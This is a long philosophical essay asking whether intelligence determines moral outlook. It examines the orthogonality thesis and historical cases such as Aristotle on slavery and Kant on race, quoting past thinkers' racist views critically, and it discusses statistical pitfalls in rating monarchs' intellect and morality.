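# Does Intelligence Determine Moral Outlook?

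## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

Philosophers have long asked whether intelligence shapes moral outlook, and psychologists took up the question in the twentieth century. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly, which would make moral failure a failure of understanding. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so a person could understand a great deal and still not care. The hope that understanding makes people good persisted into the era of intelligence testing. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review of the research, quotes the popular science writer Albert Wiggam, who declared in 1941 that science had shown that moral character rises with intelligence.

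People still readily infer that a more intelligent agent is a more moral one. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of the studies, people rated an AI system, read that a breakthrough had sharply raised its intelligence, and then rated it as more moral than before, although they had learned nothing about its morals.

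A historical argument against the hope is that many of the most capable people on record defended slavery, racial hierarchy, eugenics or persecution, and most of them did so with their neighbours' agreement.

### The argument in steps

1. Some people of very high ability held moral views that most people today judge mistaken.
2. Most of their contemporaries, able or not, held much the same views.
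3. So high ability did not fix their moral outlook.
4. The norms of their era, meaning the moral views that a society teaches, rewards and takes for granted at a given time, largely did.

Armstrong opens *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 philosophy paper, with a short version of the argument. He writes that scientists and mathematicians are the stock examples of high intelligence, yet their ethics have been "all over the map", from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. He also says that many other scientists were entirely conventional for their society. The variety in their ethics suggests that intelligence does not determine moral outlook. That many were conventional suggests that a person's era influences it, though any variety among people of the same era counts somewhat against that.

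The conclusion about the era therefore needs more evidence than the conclusion about ability. The premise about contemporaries is fairly safe for ancient slavery. In the University of Colorado's *Slaves ‘a necessity’*, the historian Noel Lenski describes slaveholding as prevalent across world cultures and says that the ancients saw it as a necessity. But sharing a view with one's contemporaries does not prove that their norms produced it. A slave-owning philosopher also had a financial interest in slavery. Dissenters grew up under the same norms too, so the fourth step includes the word "largely".

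### Intelligence and moral outlook

Intelligence here means the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems. In studies of people, it means what intelligence tests measure. This is close to common usage. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a 1996 task force of the American Psychological Association, which described how people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to their surroundings, learn from experience and overcome obstacles by reasoning. The psychologist Keith Stanovich would limit the word to the abilities the tests measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

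None of these definitions includes having good ends. The same review cites the neuroscientist Horace Barlow for the idea that intelligence shows itself chiefly in reaching right answers rather than wrong ones. If moral questions have right answers, and those answers count toward intelligence, then anyone who defends slavery shows a lack of intelligence to that extent. The link between intelligence and morality would then hold by definition and no historical case could be evidence against it, whereas a narrower definition leaves the link open to testing.

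Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at finding means to an end. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. Derek Parfit, for example, thought certain preferences were irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man might still be excellent at planning, so a finding about intelligence in Bostrom's sense need not hold for rationality in Parfit's.

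Education is what teachers and schools have given a person, and knowledge is what the person has learned and got right. *Intelligence and Moral Development* uses an example to show how much knowledge can differ from ability. In a population where 2 people in 10,000 have a disease, a randomly chosen person tests positive on a test that catches 99 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, about two sick people and 500 healthy ones would test positive, so the person is probably healthy, but most people conclude that the person is very probably ill. A lesson about base rates, which medical schools now commonly teach, corrects this mistake. Some moral ideas may be similar, so a very able person could lack one that an average pupil learns two centuries later.

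Wisdom, or good judgement about what matters and how to act on it, raises a different problem. Hardly anyone would call a defender of slavery wise, however intelligent he was, so "wise people have sound values" is nearly true by definition. Researchers have also blurred the terms. The review criticizes many studies for treating pupils' giftedness or high marks as if they were intelligence.

Moral outlook is what a person holds to be right, wrong and worth caring about. It differs from moral conduct, which is how well the person behaves. Wiggam thought that brilliant children choose the right conduct because they see that it will probably have the best consequences. If so, their honesty might reflect good forecasting rather than a better moral outlook. People can also do what they believe to be wrong. Lenski observes that slaveholders today know that slavery is considered depraved, while ancient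 slaveholders had little reason to think so.

A moral outlook also differs from skill with moral questions, because it includes what a person cares about. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that someone might write excellent ethics papers and give sound advice while remaining unmoved by any of it. Such a person has moral understanding of a sort, but that understanding doesn't determine what they care about.

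### Three claims about intelligence and morality

The sentence "intelligence makes people moral" can mean at least three things. The sufficiency claim is that enough intelligence guarantees a correct moral outlook. Socrates held a view close to this, but about knowledge rather than intelligence. The tendency claim is that more intelligence makes a better moral outlook more likely, other things being equal. The convergence claim is that all minds would reach the same moral outlook if they were intelligent and informed enough. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered one route to convergence when he argued that any agent who reasons consistently must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

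Now take a single brilliant defender of slavery, and grant for the moment that slavery is wrong.

| Claim | Effect of the single case | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Refutes it within the human range | One clear counterexample |
| Tendency | Leaves it open | Comparisons of many people of similar education, wealth and era |
| Convergence | Barely touches it | Arguments about minds abler and better informed than any person so far |

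The qualification "within the human range" is needed because a defender of the sufficiency claim can answer any counterexample by saying that the person was not intelligent enough. That answer is consistent, but it puts the threshold above almost everyone who has ever lived, so the claim can no longer explain why people differ in moral outlook.

A numerical example shows how the tendency claim can be true despite many exceptions. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, 15 points on most intelligence tests. Suppose that a perfect score for moral outlook existed, that both scores followed a bell curve, and that r between them were 0.3 (an invented figure). People with an intelligence score of 130, two standard deviations above average,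 would then average 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in moral outlook. Their moral outlook scores would still vary around that point, with a spread of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so about 26 percent of them would fall below the general average. Intelligence and moral outlook would be positively related in this imagined population, even though many highly intelligent people in it could be bigots.

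A list of names cannot settle the matter for the other side either. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson defends a tendency claim. He says that Nazis with doctorates and professorships were "mostly mediocrities", with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions, and he lists many first-rate minds on the Allied side. Armstrong's list of able scientists who did evil includes two others from Nazi Germany, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard. Both men picked their examples by hand, and neither compares the share of very able people who supported the regime with the share of everyone else who did. Aaronson also shifts from intelligence to education and knowledge, which he credits with widening empathy and ending slavery. Education and knowledge could improve people's goals even if raw ability had no effect.

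The convergence claim applies to minds that are both intelligent enough and informed enough. A defender of slavery who had false beliefs about the people he enslaved was not informed enough, however intelligent he was, so the claim does not apply to him.

### Judging the past by the present

The argument's first premise relies on what most people today judge mistaken, and one may ask why their judgement should count. Part of the worry is about fairness to past thinkers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Responding to Morally Flawed Historical Philosophers and Philosophies* (2018) describes the view that nobody can challenge every assumption that later generations will find indefensible, so past thinkers may deserve partial or complete forgiveness.

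Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, distinguishes an act's being wrong from the agent's being to blame for it. He argues that people who do not believe they are acting wrongly, and who have not mismanaged their beliefs, are blameless. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, replies that many of them are still blameworthy. The argument about intelligence does not depend on who is right, since it requires only that people be mistaken, not that they be blameworthy.

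The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams described a kind of culpable ignorance in which people choose not to know something they could easily have known. *Culture and Responsibility* objects that an ordinary Greek could not easily see that slavery was wrong, because oppression itself kept him from seeing what the oppressed were capable of. If that is right, ancient defenders of slavery partly lacked information, so their example is weaker evidence against the convergence claim.

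A writer in The Philosopher remarks that we feel moral offence at ancient slavery yet seem to lack a sound justification for thinking that our judgement of it is correct. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that nearly every society has had grave moral blind spots, so ours probably has them too. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams also calculates that someone who is 95 percent sure, of each of 15 independent practices, that it is not a moral catastrophe should be only about 46 percent sure that none of the 15 is one (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

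Williams's reasoning, however, starts from the assumption that past societies went wrong, so it does not clear the able defenders of slavery of moral error. If our society has also gone wrong, then the ablest people alive today mostly share its errors, which gives the historical argument more examples. The relativist does threaten the opening premise, by denying that there is any moral truth beyond what people or societies hold, and so denying that anyone in the past made a moral error.

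A weaker premise avoids the relativist's objection: two equally intelligent people can disagree about whether slavery is permissible. If intelligence determined moral outlook, people of equal intelligence would always share the same outlook. Their disagreement therefore shows that intelligence does not determine moral outlook, without anyone having to decide which of them is right.

Even the weaker premise refutes the sufficiency claim up to the level of ability that the pair share. If some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, as moral realism holds, the two cannot both be right about slavery, so one of them is mistaken despite that ability. If there is no such truth, there is no correct outlook for intelligence to guarantee.

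Two people who disagree about morality are evidence against the convergence claim only if they are equal in ability, which is hard to establish for the dead. Their disagreement must also be fundamentally moral, so that it would persist even if they agreed on the facts. Williams imagines two advocates of genocide, one who thinks it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus and another who believes in a Jewish conspiracy to overthrow civilization. The second man is wrong about a fact, so a disagreement with him might end once he learned the truth.

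Giving up the stronger premise also removes the standard of correctness needed to say that the defender of slavery erred, that abolition was progress, or that more intelligent people have *better* outlooks. The tendency claim then loses its meaning, leaving only claims about whether outlooks vary with ability or era. *Bounded Morality* (2026) takes a middle position, using "moral progress" to mean only better performance against a fixed objective, without supposing that one morality is uniquely correct. A researcher could similarly choose a fixed measure, such as how many kinds of people someone extends moral concern to, and test whether abler people do better on it. A critic could still reject the measure.

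### Possibility and correlation

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom proposed the thesis for artificial agents and presents it as a claim about what is logically possible. Armstrong defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal *can exist*, and declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely.

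Two traits can be strongly correlated even when any combination of them is possible. On a graph of height and weight, the axes are at right angles, and every point between them represents a body that could exist, including that of a very tall person who weighs very little. Real people still cluster along a slope, because taller people tend to be heavier. In the same way, a brilliant and cruel person can exist in a population where brilliance and kindness mostly go together.

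The name "orthogonality thesis" can be confusing because many statisticians read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two small polls of people interested in the subject. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. When the question was reworded, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls show little more than that people use both readings, since there were few respondents and a comment may have swayed the later poll. Armstrong's own opening mixes the two readings when it uses scientists as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently "to some extent", which is a claim about correlation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It calls paperclip-maximizing AI scenarios unrealistic because they assume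 an absolute separation of intelligence from values, but a claim about what could exist doesn't assume that separation.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so showing that it holds for human beings takes only examples of very able people with very different aims, and there are plenty. It is a mistake to test the thesis by looking for a correlation between test scores and kindness or crime. Whether intelligence and goals are correlated among humans is a separate question, which only measurements of many people can answer. Aaronson separates possibility from likelihood when he accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist but denies that one would come about easily.

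Even a real correlation between intelligence and moral outlook would not show what causes it. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems today tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, and they attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety training. Schooling could have a similar effect on people if societies give their most able children more of it and teach them the morals of the time.

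## Great thinkers and the moral views of their time

Aristotle, David Hume, Immanuel Kant and the British eugenicists appear on most lists of brilliant people with repugnant views. All of them explained their reasons in writing, and each had a critic living at about the same time. We can therefore ask whether each thinker kept his view despite knowing the objection or never encountered it.

### Aristotle on natural slavery

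In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle asks whether anyone is a slave by nature and says the question is not difficult to answer. He argues that wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body, and that this benefits both. In his view, some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul. He says these people do their best work with their bodies and can follow reasoning but have no reason of their own. He concludes that they are better off with a master, just as tame animals are better off under human rule.

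Even if the better should rule the worse, Aristotle gives almost no evidence that natural slaves exist. He admits that nobody can identify them by sight, because slaves often have the bodies of free men and souls are invisible. He also defines a natural slave partly as someone who can belong to another man "and therefore" does, which is close to circular. Scholars still disagree about what sort of defect he thought natural slaves had. Borçin (2024), in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*, reports a widespread view that he thought the defect permanent, though scholars who hold this view disagree about whether he considered natural slaves properly human.

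Aristotle reports that some people consider slavery contrary to nature, a product of law alone, and therefore unjust. He concedes part of their case, accepting that law and force can enslave people who are not slaves by nature. Greeks took many of their slaves in war, so this concession could have led him to condemn much of the slavery around him, but he doesn't pursue it.

Aristotle doesn't name these opponents, but Alcidamas, a teacher of rhetoric, expressed a similar view. An ancient commentator preserved his remark that God set everyone free and nature has made no one a slave. Alcidamas was defending the independence of the Messenians, a Greek people whom Sparta had long held in subjection. He may have been thinking only of Greeks, although his words cover everybody, and little of his speech survives. *Culture and Responsibility* excuses the ordinary Greek because oppression hid what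 the oppressed were capable of. That excuse works less well for Aristotle, who knew the objection to slavery and recorded it. Alcidamas had the better view on this question, though few scholars would rank him near Aristotle as a thinker.

### Hume's footnote and Beattie's reply

Hume's essay "Of National Characters", in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, is mostly an argument against explaining peoples by their physical surroundings. Hume says that the human mind is "of a very imitative nature" and that manners spread through a society by a kind of contagion. Each generation then takes on the manners of the last more deeply, because people are most impressionable as children. This is a fair theory of how the norms of an era take hold. Hume also remarks at the start of the essay that the vulgar judge whole nations without exception, but sensible people don't.

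David Hume wrote in a footnote he added in the early 1750s that he suspected Black people, and all other nonwhite peoples, were naturally inferior to whites. *Race and the Enlightenment*, an anthology put online in 2016, reprints the text. As evidence, he claimed that no nonwhite people had produced a civilized nation, an eminent individual, or any arts and sciences. He added that enslaved Africans across Europe had shown no ingenuity, while uneducated whites often rose to distinction. He had heard of a learned Black man in Jamaica and compared him to a parrot that speaks a few words.

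James Beattie, a professor of moral philosophy in Aberdeen, answered Hume in 1770. He argued that Hume's claims, even if true, would prove nothing about nature, since the inhabitants of Britain and France had been just as "savage" two thousand years earlier. He added that nobody could know such things without meeting every Black person who had ever lived. He also pointed out that the claims were false, citing the empires of Peru and Mexico and the enslaved Africans in Europe who had become excellent craftsmen and musicians. Few of them were famous, he explained, because a man who cannot read, speaks no European language and may do only what his master orders has no real chance of becoming known as a genius. Beattie thought that calling such a man a member of an inferior species for that reason made as much sense as saying it of any European who had failed to become a king.

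None of this required unusual intelligence, and Hume already had most of the ideas he needed. His own essay says that poverty and hard labour dull the minds of common people and that oppressive government drives out the liberal arts. He could have applied both remarks to slaves. Qu (2025), in *Hume's Cultural Bigotry*, argues that Hume's racism broke several of his own rules of reasoning, including his preference for simple explanations, but that his contempt for other *cultures* did not. If Qu is right, more careful reasoning on Hume's own terms would have removed his racism but not his contempt for other cultures.

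Hume revised the footnote, and the version printed after his death drops the claim about all the other peoples and says there was "scarcely ever" a civilized Black nation, where he had first written "never". The anthology's editor thinks he was responding to Beattie. If so, Hume withdrew the claims that Beattie's examples most strongly challenged and kept the conclusion about Black people.

According to Theories of Race, a website on the history of the subject, Hume's views on race were widely held, but he stated them more directly than anyone else at the time except Voltaire. Eugene Miller, who edited Hume's essays, notes that Hume also strongly opposed slavery. Hume therefore shared a prejudice of his time while rejecting a practice that others used it to defend, which makes it hard to judge his moral outlook as a whole.

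Beattie's contemporaries might for a while have thought him abler than Hume, because his book sold very well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Beattie (1735—1803)* says that its fame and his philosophical reputation soon faded, and the University of Sioux Falls' *James Beattie (1735-1803)* calls the book hardly a refutation of Hume's thought. Beattie was certainly bright. Watt, in *James Beattie (1735-1803)*, describes a small farmer's son who came top of his class and won a university bursary at 14. He later lectured against slavery for decades and prepared a petition to Parliament against the slave trade. But he still shared some of his era's views, taking for granted that Africans and Native Americans were barbarous and had no sciences.

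### Kant on race

Kant is the hardest case, because his moral theory seems to forbid the slavery he defended. He argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that nobody may use a human being merely as a means, but in lectures from around the same time he told students which African peoples were most desirable as slaves.

*Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* (Kleingeld, 2007) describes how Kant in those years divided humanity into four races and held that only whites had every talent. He thought that people from India could learn the arts but could not handle abstract concepts, that Africans could be trained only as slaves, and that Native Americans were incapable of any culture. In 1788 he cited with approval a text arguing that freed Black slaves would never work well without coercion.

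Some philosophers have tried to remove the contradiction. Charles Mills proposed that when Kant wrote "everyone" he meant whites, and that he regarded other races as less than persons. Kleingeld objects that Kant counted all the races as human and all humans as persons, so he was a universalist who contradicted himself. On her reading, Kant already held a principle that ruled out slavery, yet he did not draw that conclusion, even though he could follow an argument as well as anyone in Europe.

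Kant also had critics. The philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder rejected the whole concept of race and offered much evidence against ranking peoples. Georg Forster, who had sailed around the world with Captain Cook and knew many non-Europeans, accused Kant of bending the facts to fit a theory. He also attacked slavery and white supremacy. Kant replied at length but left many of Forster's factual objections unanswered. He claimed that nature had made the races unfit for new climates in order to discourage them from migrating. Kleingeld points out that this argument is circular. A third critic, the physician Johann Daniel Metzger, attacked only Kant's account of heredity, denying that any human feature is passed on permanently. He did not object to ranking people, and wrote that whites had the largest brains and were the ideal of human beauty.

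Scholars disagree about whether Kant eventually changed his mind. Both sides accept that he ranked the races into the early 1790s and that he condemned European colonial practices from 1795. Kleingeld (2024), in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, contrasts a 1792 lecture, in which Kant reportedly said that only Black people "were created for" plantation labour, with *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), in which he called the Caribbean sugar islands the site of the most gruesome slavery. Kant had earlier justified colonial rule by saying that other races could not govern themselves, but now he required treaties with them and looked forward to a lawful union of all peoples. Kleingeld infers that he had dropped the hierarchy.

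Lu-Adler argues in *Kant and Slavery* (2022) that Kant never became a racial egalitarian. She says that his late remarks on slavery either concern something other than the race-based slavery of the colonies or, at best, use that slavery as a warning about labour practices in Europe. She has also pointed out that a person can oppose colonialism and still rank the races, and that Kant never retracted his ranking. In *Kant, the Political Economy of Colonial Slavery, and Racial Capitalism* (2026), she adds that he refrained from calling colonial slavery an unjust institution.

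Kant's writing in 1795 plainly expresses moral outrage at colonialism, which supports Kleingeld's reading on that subject. It is weaker evidence about whether he abandoned his racial hierarchy, because his later silence fits either reading. The dispute has limited bearing on the question of intelligence, because Kant ranked the races until he was nearly 70, including during the decade of his greatest work. If he did change his mind after that, greater intelligence was hardly the cause, and Kleingeld notes that Kant left no indication of when or why he changed it.

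### The eugenicists and Chesterton

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, introduced the statistical idea of correlation. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he showed that eminent men have far more eminent relatives than chance would predict, and he concluded that talent is largely inherited. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock through breeding. He feared that the ablest people were having too few children, and he thought it kinder to influence births than to let natural selection act through early deaths.

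His successors were at least as gifted. Karl Pearson, who gave the correlation coefficient its standard form, concluded in a 1925 study with Margaret Moul that Jewish immigrant children in London were somewhat inferior, on average, to the native population. R. A. Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and population genetics, devoted the last five chapters of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) to human society. He argued that prosperous families were dying out because small families rise more easily in social status, and he favoured family allowances that grew with the parents' income. He also campaigned to legalize voluntary sterilization.

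Galton's data could not separate the effects of genes from those of money, schooling and connections, because eminent families pass on all of them. Even with a perfect science of heredity, deciding whose children are worth having would still require a moral judgment.

G. K. Chesterton, a journalist and novelist who had studied art and never took a degree, stressed this second point in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). He had opposed the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let the authorities confine people they classed as "feeble-minded". Chesterton thought the term so loose that officials could apply it to almost any poor person. He denied that anyone knew enough about heredity to hold such power, and he blamed poverty on employers and landlords, while the eugenicists blamed heredity. He could not have followed Fisher's mathematics, but his argument did not depend on it. His own writing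 about Jews, however, is often hostile, so his moral outlook was not better in every respect.

Eugenics fits the historical argument less well than people assume. Galton told an audience in 1904 that it had to enter the national conscience like a new religion, which suggests that not everyone accepted it yet. In 1931 the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against letting a member introduce a bill for voluntary sterilization. Many educated professionals supported eugenics, but in Britain it was a reformers' cause, based on common assumptions about class and race. The eugenicists' intellectual ability may have helped them construct a new moral error, which can't be blamed entirely on the norms of the era.

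### Bentham, Condorcet and Lay

Other thinkers disagreed with their contemporaries in ways that most people now admire. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay in about 1785 against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He argued that the participants consented to the act and evidently enjoyed it, and that it did little of its supposed damage to health, population and marriage. He did not accept other people's disgust as a reason to punish anyone. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he applied the same test to animals, arguing that what matters is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

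The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published an attack on slavery in 1781 and an essay on women's citizenship in 1790. In the essay, he argued that men have rights because they can feel, acquire moral ideas and reason about them. Women can do all of this too, he wrote, so either no human being has true rights or all have the same ones. He answered the objection that pregnancy made women unfit for public life by pointing out that nobody proposed to disenfranchise men who had gout every winter. Despite his argument for equal rights, he wanted slavery to end gradually, over decades.

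Benjamin Lay had little schooling. He worked as a shepherd, glove-maker and sailor before he kept a shop in Barbados around 1718, where he saw planters starve and torture the people they enslaved. He later settled in Pennsylvania among fellow Quakers, many of whom owned slaves, and in 1738 he published a book calling such Quakers apostates. At their annual meeting that year, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red berry juice, spattering the slaveholders nearby with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. Twenty years later, shortly before he died, they resolved to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

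Bentham and Condorcet were clearly more intelligent than most of their peers. Bentham entered Oxford at twelve, and Condorcet became secretary of the French Academy of Sciences. But they were no more intelligent than Hume or Kant, so intelligence alone does not explain their moral views. We can infer little about Lay's intelligence from his lack of schooling, since he read a great deal and nobody ever tested him.

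Their circumstances also differed from those of their peers. Bentham had a private income, though even he did not publish his essay on sex between men. Condorcet published his book on slavery under the name of an invented Swiss pastor. Lay and Forster had met the people whom others theorized about. But circumstances don't fully explain these men's views any more than ability does. Many sailors and shopkeepers saw slavery in Barbados and kept profiting from it, while Condorcet opposed it without ever visiting a colony.

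### Why a list of names cannot show a rate

In a hypothetical society of 10,000 people, 200 are very able. Everyone either conforms to a cruel practice or dissents from it. The numbers are invented.

| | Conforming | Dissenting | Total | Share dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 180 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Average | 9,604 | 196 | 9,800 | 2% |

Able people in this society are five times as likely to dissent as average people, so the tendency claim is true here. Yet a historian could write an accurate book about its 180 brilliant defenders of cruelty, or about its dissenters of average ability, who make up 196 of the 216 dissenters, or 91 percent. A reader of either book might conclude that intelligence makes no difference.

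Now suppose that only 2 of the 200 able people dissent, a rate of 1 percent. Able people are then *less* likely to dissent than average people, so the tendency claim is false. Yet the first historian's list looks much the same, growing from 180 names to 198. Famous offenders are all able people who conformed, and we can learn almost nothing from the number of such people without the counts for the other three groups. We can test the tendency claim only by comparing the dissent rates of able and average people.

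The historical record makes that comparison very hard. Able people leave books, while the opinions of average people are mostly lost. Later generations also remember dissenters more readily when they agree with them. And the table counts all dissent as good, though Galton dissented in a direction that most people now deplore.

Listing more great thinkers who held a moral view adds less evidence for it than it seems to. Condorcet proved that a majority becomes more reliable as it grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. Able people who learned their morals from the same books and teachers don't judge independently, so a hundred of them defending slavery may be no stronger evidence than a few.

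### Power and moral reasoning

"The norms of an era" is a vague explanation because it leaves out why those norms went wrong where they did. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that social power biases the moral reasoning of those who hold it. Powerful people easily mistake what they want for what is right, and they can ignore anyone who complains, so moral argument alone rarely moves them. Organized challenge, including petitions, boycotts and revolts, corrects the bias, above all when the people who suffer under a practice take part and make their claims impossible to ignore.

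Anderson also partly answers the worry about judging the past by the present. She counts a change of view as progress if it came from correcting a known bias, so she doesn't start by assuming that today's view is correct. One may object that people must still agree on what counts as a bias, and a slaveholder would have said that the abolitionists were the biased ones.

Experience can settle part of such a dispute. The text that Kant endorsed included a prediction that freed slaves would not work unless forced to. After Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, they did work, although many preferred their own plots to the sugar plantations.

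Aristotle fits her account well. He owned slaves and understood how his class benefited from slavery, since he remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. El Nabolsy argues in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery* that Aristotle's theory of slavery is ideological in the Marxist sense and makes no sense apart from his social and economic position. The eugenicists fit too, since they were successful professionals who concluded that people like themselves had the most valuable children.

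Hume and Kant are less clear cases. The historian Felix Waldmann found a letter of 1766 in which Hume encouraged his patron, Lord Hertford, to buy a slave plantation, but Hume had written the footnote more than a decade earlier. Lu-Adler finds that Kant benefited from slave labour only indirectly, as most prosperous Europeans did. An interest that weak and widely shared can't explain why Kant ranked the races while Forster attacked the ranking.

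Bentham and Condorcet are hard to explain on any strong version of Anderson's account. Bentham wrote with no organized movement of homosexual men pressing him, and Condorcet argued for women's citizenship against the interests of his own sex, before women had much of a movement. Reasoning alone seems to have led both men far from the prevailing views, but it did not change their societies. England hanged men for sodomy until 1835, and French women first voted in 1945. Anderson is mainly explaining how whole societies change, so these two cases leave that explanation largely intact.

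Eugenics raises a different difficulty because it was also an organized movement, with societies, journals and campaigns. Organization alone evidently doesn't correct moral error. For Anderson's account to hold, the challenge must come from, or at least include, the people a practice harms, and the people eugenicists wanted to sterilize had almost no say.

Power may also lead people to use their intelligence to defend conclusions that benefit them. Aristotle's theory of slavery, for example, is more elaborate than an ordinary slaveholder would have needed. This would help explain why intelligence did so little to protect these men from bias. It doesn't show that intelligence generally makes bias worse, because nobody has compared them with less intelligent people who had the same interests.

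### What biography can establish

Aristotle defended slavery, and Kant argued for a racial hierarchy. If these views were wrong, then intelligence as high as theirs does not guarantee correct moral views.

The critics Alcidamas, Beattie and Forster reached their conclusions with the knowledge of their own day, so the norms of an era did not make dissent impossible. They also did not need to be more intelligent than the thinkers who held the opposing view.

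These cases cannot show how strongly intelligence and moral outlook are related, however many one collects, because historians chose them for the people's fame and their shocking or admirable views. A fair estimate would need a group chosen without regard to its members' morals, such as every member of a royal family, and separate ratings of each person's ability and character.

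## Intelligence and character measured in historical groups

Frederick Adams Woods, an American physician and biologist, tried to avoid hand-picked examples by grading whole royal families. *An “American Galton”* (McCann and Fiorito, 2025) describes his objection to Francis Galton's method of starting with eminent men and tracing their relatives. Woods thought this let a researcher select, perhaps unconsciously, the cases that would prove his point. His rule was to follow blood relationships and include every relative he could find anything about.

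Woods published the results as a series of magazine articles in 1902 and 1903, and then as a 1906 book that covered 832 people. He graded each person from 1 to 10 for intellect and separately for morality. He worked mainly from biographical dictionaries, and Asdell (1948), in a study of mental ability among inbred people, quotes him as saying that he based his estimates on the adjectives biographers and historians used. In *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty*, one of the original articles in Popular Science Monthly, Woods gives Frederick I of Prussia only a 3, although Frederick's father had left him an increasingly important state.

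This design avoids the main fault of a list of great thinkers, because a dull but decent prince counts as much as a brilliant but immoral one. Royals also had roughly similar rank and wealth, so class differences are less likely to explain why some behaved better than others.

The psychologist Edward L. Thorndike applied Woods's method again in a 1936 paper on intellect and morality in rulers. Decades later, Dean Keith Simonton extended the ratings to 342 European monarchs. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with leadership and at 0.23 with morality (Simonton, 2018, *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*).

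There are good reasons to doubt the correlation of 0.23, but even at face value it supports only a weak tendency for more intelligent monarchs to be more moral. If both ratings followed a bell curve, about 32 percent of monarchs two standard deviations above average in intelligence would still be below average in morality.

### The halo effect

Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) described how army officers rated their subordinates. An officer who thought well of a man in one respect tended to rate him highly in others, as if the man had a halo. Even ratings of physique correlated at 0.28 with ratings of character. That is slightly higher than Simonton's figure for intelligence and morality, yet few people would take it as evidence that men with better physiques have better characters.

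A fairly small halo effect could produce the whole correlation among monarchs. Suppose their intelligence and morality were unrelated, but a rater's general impression of each ruler accounted for 23 percent of the variance in each set of grades (variance measures how much the grades differ from one another). The two sets of grades would then correlate at 0.23.

The halo effect can bias these ratings twice, first when the biographer forms an impression of the king and again when the rater reads the biography. In a second book, published in 1913, Woods graded more than 300 reigns and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the ruler's ability and the condition of the country. He concluded that able rulers had caused the good conditions, but historians may have called rulers able because their countries did well.

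Simonton acknowledges that the raters of monarchs knew whom they were rating. For his later work on American presidents, a research team took descriptions from biographies and removed all identifying details, and a separate team rated the anonymous extracts. This removes much of the raters' halo effect but not the biographers'. He also notes that historians' ratings of presidents for character and integrity do not correlate very highly with their ratings for accomplishment or leadership. This suggests that people who rate historical figures can judge some qualities separately, so a halo effect does not necessarily explain the result for monarchs.

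Errors can also lower the measured correlation. If half the variance in each set of grades were random noise, a true correlation of 0.46 would appear as 0.23. The real relationship among these monarchs could therefore be stronger than the published figure or absent altogether.

### Morality by the standards of 1900

Even perfectly accurate grades would have measured morality as Woods and his sources understood it, which is a more serious problem for the question of whether intelligence frees people from the norms of their era. A biographer in 1900 would probably have praised a king for being pious, temperate and faithful to his wife, qualities that were also considered virtues in 1500. If able monarchs were somewhat better at living up to these standards, the grades would show a positive correlation between intelligence and morality even if no monarch had ever questioned slavery or religious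 persecution.

Woods treated the Portuguese royal line as one of the healthiest in Europe, with wise and strong rulers for twelve generations. Portuguese kings of the fifteenth century licensed the first Atlantic trade in enslaved Africans. A rater today might judge their morality mainly by that trade, and the correlation between morality and intelligence could then change considerably.

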